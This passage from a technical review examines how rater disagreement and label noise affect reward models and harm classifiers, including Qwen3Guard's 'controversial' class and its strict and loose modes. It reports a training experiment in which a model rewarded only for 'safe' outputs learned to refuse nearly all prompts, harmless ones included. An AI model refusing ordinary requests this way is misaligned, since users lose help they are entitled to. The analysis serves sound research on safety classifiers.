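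They trained reward models either on one combined label per pair or on every vote separately. They then measured how strongly each model favoured its own preferred response on 500 new examples from each dataset. These are the average win probabilities that the Bradley-Terry models predicted:

| Raters' view of the pair | MultiPref, combined | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, combined | HelpSteer2, every vote |
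|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on the winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models made similar predictions for disputed pairs and pairs with an agreed winner, even after training on every vote. One HelpSteer2 model, which predicted scores instead of win probabilities, gave an average score gap of 1.57 for agreed pairs, 1.22 for disputed pairs and 0.86 for ties. The gap for disputed pairs was smaller than for agreed pairs, but still more than three quarters of its size.

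Part of this confidence comes from the measure, which always uses the response that the model prefers. Errors in either direction therefore push the average above 50%, even for perfect ties. Training on every vote also lowered the average for ties in MultiPref from 66% to 58%.

These results count against the idea that a reward model will simply learn how often raters choose each response, but they are about disagreement between raters more than doubt. The researchers had excluded the pairs on which every rater was lukewarm, and they trace over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. Raters who disagree about which response is better may all be certain, in which case an "undecided" option wouldn't have changed their votes.

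Since a single reward can't distinguish such a split from indifference, both groups of researchers also trained models that predict an average reward and a spread for each response. For Zhang and colleagues, this improved the separation of disputed from agreed pairs by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the votes contained information about disagreement that the ordinary reward models had not used.

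However, comparisons alone don't determine the spread. If a model doubles every average and every spread, its predicted win probabilities stay the same. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labeling whether each response meets a low and a high quality threshold. With MultiPref data, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1%. Other AI models supplied the quality labels, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from those models rather than from the better treatment of disagreement.

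### Reversed labels

Some people don't notice when somebody reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People noticed in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

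This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are guesses, because the participants could no longer see the responses side by side, and some may have had a preference but forgotten the text. Some of their explanations matched the response they had originally chosen. A better sign of weak preferences is that the participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset before training. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a model with 86 million parameters, as did reversing 33% for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy was much less affected, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, as one would expect if random errors shrink the gaps but rarely change which response gets the higher reward.

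A random guess reverses a label only half the time, so raters would have to guess on about 33% or 65% of the pairs to halve the gaps. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of pairs from the same dataset, about 20% of answers expressed no clear preference. If forced choice had turned all of these into random guesses, about 10% of the labels would have been reversed. Based on Wu's figures, this would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by about one point.

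Which labels Wu reversed mattered more than how many. In another test, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest reward gaps or on those with the smallest. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the reward signal intact, and the smaller model's preference flipped on 23% of pairs. Doing so on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the preference flipped on 40%. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, flipped 44%.

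Wu's test is weaker evidence against forcing choices on borderline pairs than it seems, because it imitates raters who choose wrongly on every close pair. Unsure raters who guess at random reverse only half of the close labels, and the average target for a close pair is then 0.5, which is nearly right. Real raters could come near the test's conditions if they shared a misleading habit, such as picking the longer response whenever they can't decide. The test is therefore more relevant to shared habits than to random guessing.

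Developers can miss this damage if they watch only the reward model's own scores. When Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than random choice, yet its scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of answers available.

### Random noise and doubt at the boundary

Harm classifiers can also tolerate many bad labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled examples, then retrained it with a random share of the labels corrupted. Its average F1 score on public tests of harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals was 83.0 with clean labels, 82.2 with 10% corrupted, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%. The score of a smaller model with a different design fell further, from 80.0 to 75.4.

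Random errors are the least harmful kind. Na corrupted each label independently of what the text said. If the errors flip the labels, then at any rate below 50% the more common label for each kind of text stays more common, so a classifier with enough data makes the same decisions. Doubt, however, is concentrated near the boundary, and a habit shared by annotators can push all the doubtful labels in one direction.

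Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 texts are borderline, and raters with enough time and context would call 300 of these harmful. In each row of the table, 300 of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

| Source of the wrong labels | Borderline texts labelled "harmful" |
|---|---|
| Random slips across all 10,000 texts | 31% |
| Coin tosses on 600 of the borderline texts | 42% |
| The rule "when in doubt, harmful" on borderline texts | 60% |

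If a filter blocks texts with a harm probability above 0.5, only the shared rule changes whether it blocks the borderline texts. At a threshold of 0.4, the coin tosses also change this. Either change would barely affect results on a test set of mostly clear texts, because only 3% of the labels are wrong.

Random errors can do more damage at a strict threshold than an F1 score suggests. If raters accidentally reverse 10% of all labels, a kind of text that is always harmless gets a harm probability of 10%. Redwood Research's filter, with its threshold of 0.18%, would then have rejected everything until the developers moved the threshold. Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts when it could block at most 1% of harmless ones. But Na reports the results for corrupted labels only as F1 scores, which don't show how much label errors would reduce that 44.8%.

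### Which experiments involved harmful outputs

Na trained both classifiers to detect harm, but the label errors were artificial. Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied general preferences, where most disagreements are about style, although safety refusals played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Liu and colleagues and Wu used Anthropic's dataset, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they didn't examine borderline harmful outputs separately. The psychophysical experiments used lines, patterns and spots.

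None of these studies compares forced and three-way labelling of the same borderline harmful outputs. NVIDIA's work on AEGIS comes close, but the researchers converted the undecided answers themselves, so the results don't show what the raters would have chosen under forced choice. The injury project had an "Unsure" option in training but not in its final tests, which used different texts.

Developers can cheaply check how their own raters behave by letting them answer "about equal" or "unsure" and then asking for a best guess. Liu and colleagues imagine this procedure in their proof. With ν at 2 and a true gap of 1, the guesses would split 58 to 42 if raters lean toward the better response and 50 to 50 if they toss a coin, so telling the two apart would take several hundred guesses. A strong habit, such as picking the refusal nine times out of ten, would be obvious after twenty or thirty.

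## Building a "controversial" class from disagreement between models

A harm classifier can have a middle class even if hardly any raters were undecided. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of harm classifiers, labels prompts and responses "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Few of the team's examples had this label, so the team used disagreements between models to create more.

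### A strict classifier and a loose one

The training set contained more than 1.19 million examples. The team labelled it in several steps:

1. Several Qwen language models voted on the texts that had no label. On a hand-labelled validation set, the results of the vote had an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 balances missed harmful texts against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)
2. The team split the training set into two halves, A and B.
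3. On half A, it trained a strict classifier and a loose one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
4. Both classifiers labelled half B. If one called a text safe and the other called it unsafe, the text became "controversial".
5. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, so no classifier labelled texts it had trained on.
6. It split the data again and used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as a teacher to correct labelling errors.

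The team's account of step 3 is inconsistent. In early tests, doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, as one would expect. Yet the report says the strict classifier had extra safe examples and the loose one had extra unsafe examples. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the "controversial" labels, because swapping the two classifiers' names doesn't change which texts they disagree about.

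The ratios do matter, because they determine how much text ends up in the middle. Suppose that a share p of the labels on similar texts are "unsafe". Doubling the unsafe examples doubles the odds of "unsafe", so that classifier calls the text unsafe if p is above 1/3. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds, so the other classifier calls it unsafe only if p is above 2/3. If the team multiplied the examples by k instead of 2, the two classifiers would conflict when

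1/(1 + k) < p < k/(1 + k)

which is 0.25 to 0.75 for k = 3. The team chose its ratios by performance on validation data.

Query-by-committee also looks for disagreement, but its models all learn the same task and should agree once they have enough labels. Qwen's two classifiers would keep disagreeing about a text with a p of 0.5 no matter how much data they had. The story about the teenager, which four classifiers all scored at 0.5, would therefore be controversial. The warning about bleach and ammonia, with scores of 0.05 and 0.95, would be controversial only if the strict and loose classifiers happened to rely on different features. In practice, the method probably finds mostly texts with scores near 0.5, much as uncertainty sampling does.

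### Nobody asks a rater

In active learning, a person labels the examples that models disagree on, whereas Qwen's method automatically labels them "controversial" and adds them directly to the training set.

If the two classifiers disagree about the bleach warning, it becomes an example of controversial content, even though a rater could have settled the matter in seconds. The final classifier learns to give similar warnings the same label, so the strict setting blocks useful safety advice. If the text had been a thinly disguised recipe for poison gas, the loose setting would have let it through.

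Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to controversy. *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers about harmful topics, includes safe answers to unsafe questions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes language models that disagreed about such examples, although the task was to label only the answer. It classes this as an operational failure rather than an ambiguous policy or a difference in values. Qwen's procedure would label disagreements from all three causes "controversial".

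The opposite error is harder to notice. If people disagree about a text but both classifiers classify it as safe, its final label is "safe" whatever the setting. This could happen often, since the voters in step 1 were all Qwen models and probably have many of the same tendencies. Singh and Pakrashi's classifiers often agreed on images that people disagreed about, and people also disagreed about the PluriHarms prompts.

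A later dataset, *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how well such labels match human judgement. It uses five levels of risk for images, requests about images, and responses to those requests. For requests and responses, it combines the outputs of Qwen3Guard and two binary classifiers, which gives 12 possible combinations, from three verdicts of "safe" to three of "unsafe". It groups these combinations by how often two existing datasets labelled such examples unsafe, and calls the middle level "boundary uncertain".

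Five people then rated 600 examples on the same scale. Their most common answer matched the original label exactly 52.5% of the time and was within one level 83.8% of the time. Random guessing would match exactly about 20% of the time, so the labels are informative, but they are a poor substitute for asking people about a particular text. A third of the examples were images, whose labels came from two OpenAI models. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so some of the disagreement about requests may have arisen because it didn't have the image.

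Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on these labels, and it matched people better than the labels did, with 59.8% exact agreement. Training on many examples apparently averaged out some of the labels' errors, but it can't be relied on to remove an error that all three original classifiers share.

### Benchmarks with different policies

Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter version on four sets of prompts.

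| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |

Counting controversial prompts as safe raises the same classifier's score by 12.5 points on OpenAI's data and lowers it by 15.4 points on Aegis, so the two test sets must draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. A binary classifier that follows one test set's policy will look inaccurate on the other, even if it applies that policy perfectly.

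The conflict is mostly about prompts, since the two modes scored within 2 points of each other on six of seven English response sets. Qwen Team suggests that some benchmark developers accept borderline prompts because the language model may still answer safely, while others want to block them before the model answers.

Human indecision may explain part of the result on Aegis, because its raters could answer "Needs Caution", which a binary benchmark has to convert to harmful or harmless. Qwen Team generally followed the test settings of *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced another harm classifier. *WildGuard*'s version of the Aegis test has 233 harmful prompts (65%) and 126 harmless ones. In NVIDIA's full test set, 66% of the examples are harmful if "Needs Caution" counts as harmful, but only 53% if it counts as harmless. The benchmark therefore seems to count "Needs Caution" as harmful, which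 would favour the strict mode. For Aegis2.0, NVIDIA counted "Needs Caution" as safe, and the strict mode's lead there is only 3.6 points. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

The third class makes Qwen3Guard more adaptable, but not clearly more accurate. The team reports an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets, using the higher-scoring mode for each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third class. It averaged 85.8, while the version with the third class averaged 85.6 and 85.1 in its two modes. Developers benefit from the choice of mode only if they know which policy they want, or have enough labelled examples to find out.

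### "Controversial" as a reward

Qwen Team also used the 4-billion-parameter classifier as a reward model to train a small Qwen language model. In the first experiment, the reward was 1 if the classifier labeled both the language model's reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise, so controversial and unsafe answers both received 0.

The language model learned to refuse, which is the safest strategy under this reward. With its reasoning mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if this rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts.

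The second reward came mainly from a separate model that scored helpfulness. This reward was capped at −10 if the reasoning or answer was unsafe and at −5 if the answer was a refusal. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard classified 98.1% of the answers as safe, up from 64.7% before training.

The team specifies that "controversial" counted as not safe for the first reward, but it doesn't say whether it counted as "unsafe" for the second, whose formula penalises "unsafe" outputs without defining the term. If controversial answers escaped the penalty, training would have favoured answers that were as helpful as possible without crossing into the unsafe class. A larger Qwen model judged only 86.5% of the final answers safe, as expected if many were borderline. However, this judge was already stricter than WildGuard before the training, when it judged 47.5% of answers safe.

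Neither formula gives controversial answers a penalty of their own. The experiments also changed the treatment of refusals and helpfulness at the same time, so they can't show whether a third class improves a reward model.

### A middle class from people

In Aegis, human raters assigned the "Needs Caution" labels, which make up about 13% of the labels in the original dataset. A rater can use this label even when every classifier agrees on a text, a case that Qwen's method misses. Ghosh and colleagues gave raters the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a threat, a joke or a line from an argument.

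The policy text for the classifiers applied the human label "Needs Caution" to toxic or unethical content in general, as well as to cases of doubt or missing context, so a classifier may learn to use it for mild harm as well as for doubt. Human labels also cost far more than labels derived from model disagreement. NVIDIA's raters made 86,736 annotations over about three months.

How developers count these labels greatly affects what users see. *WildGuard* tested NVIDIA's two versions as filters for a chatbot, using 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all written to resemble attempts to get around safeguards. With the permissive version, which counts "Needs Caution" as safe, 32.7% of the harmful prompts succeeded and the chatbot refused 3.6% of the harmless ones. With the defensive version, the figures were 12.4% and 16.0%.

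A later step can undo the choice of the defensive version. The Cosmos video generator uses that version, but *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* leaves "Needs Caution" out of its list of categories that make a prompt unsafe, and any prompt outside the list counts as safe. Taken literally, this would let through prompts labeled "Needs Caution", the category that made the classifier "defensive".

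### A switch or a threshold

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that a strict/loose switch is too coarse because an application must accept or reject all controversial content at once. A bank might want to be strict about fraud and relaxed about politics, while a site for fiction writers might want the reverse. They also argue that a "controversial" label creates more work for human reviewers. Their classifier outputs a probability that the text is unsafe, and each application sets its own threshold and chooses which categories of harm to block.

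Wang and Li are right that an adjustable threshold is more flexible. If Qwen's two classifiers differ only in how much evidence they need, strict and loose modes correspond to two thresholds on one score, and an adjustable threshold also allows any setting in between. But Wang and Li are wrong to describe the "controversial" labels as "human-validated", since models produced them. They also report only one score per benchmark, so their results don't show how much an adjustable threshold helps. Their classifier scored 86.6 on OpenAI's data and 82.0 on Aegis, which beats Qwen3Guard's loose mode on the first but falls well short of its strict mode on the second.

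They also write that Qwen3Guard can't support a threshold because it outputs words. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, got around this by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe", ignoring "controversial". They tested it on 2,000 prompts that people, helped by a language model, had sorted into five levels of severity. A strict policy blocked the top four levels, a moderate policy the top three, and a loose policy the top two. Even with a separate threshold for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 75.2 under the moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one.

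Some of that drop is due to the measure. F1 tends to fall as unsafe examples become rarer, and only a quarter of the prompts count as unsafe under the loose policy, compared with half under the strict one. But Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to predict severity from 0 to 100, and its F1 fell much less on the same prompts, from 84.0 to 78.3.

Their other experiments help explain the difference. A classifier trained on binary labels had an average F1 of 64.3 across the three policies. Training it to output a continuous score, with targets derived from the same binary labels, left the average almost unchanged at 64.6. When the targets came from a language model that judged severity by written rules, and were adjusted to stay consistent with the binary labels, the average rose to 77.9.

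A threshold can't distinguish mild harm from possible serious harm if both get the same score. A score of 0.5 may belong to a mild insult, or to a coded message that is either a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. A loose policy should allow the insult, but it shouldn't allow the message just because the classifier is only half sure that it is about a bomb. Qwen's "controversial" class has the same weakness, because it comes from conflicts between binary classifiers, without separately judging how bad the harm would be.

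### What newer classifiers do with the middle

Some recent developers record disagreement without a "controversial" class. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a classifier for Polish, trains on soft labels, which give the share of people who assigned a text to each category of harm. These labels keep information that a "controversial" label would lose, but the final test does not use it. The test counts a text as hateful if at least 60% of raters said so, but counts a prediction as hateful if it is above 0.5. So if 55% of raters called a text hateful, a correct prediction of 0.55 would count as a false alarm.

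Evaluators often remove the middle class as well. *UniGuard* (2026) converts the labels of competing classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, to "safe" and "unsafe" to compare their scores. *DARWIN* (2026) interprets Qwen3Guard's output with a rule that covers "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial". Qwen3Guard's score on Aegis changes by 15 points depending on how evaluators convert "controversial", which is enough to change its place in a ranking.

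*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes a small classifier that handles most prompts and passes uncertain or high-risk ones to a larger classifier. A person reviews any prompts that remain uncertain after that. This would add to the review costs that Wang and Li want to avoid, but only for those remaining prompts. Unlike Qwen's method, this one asks a person for a judgment, and developers could add the answer to the next training set, even if it is "I can't tell".
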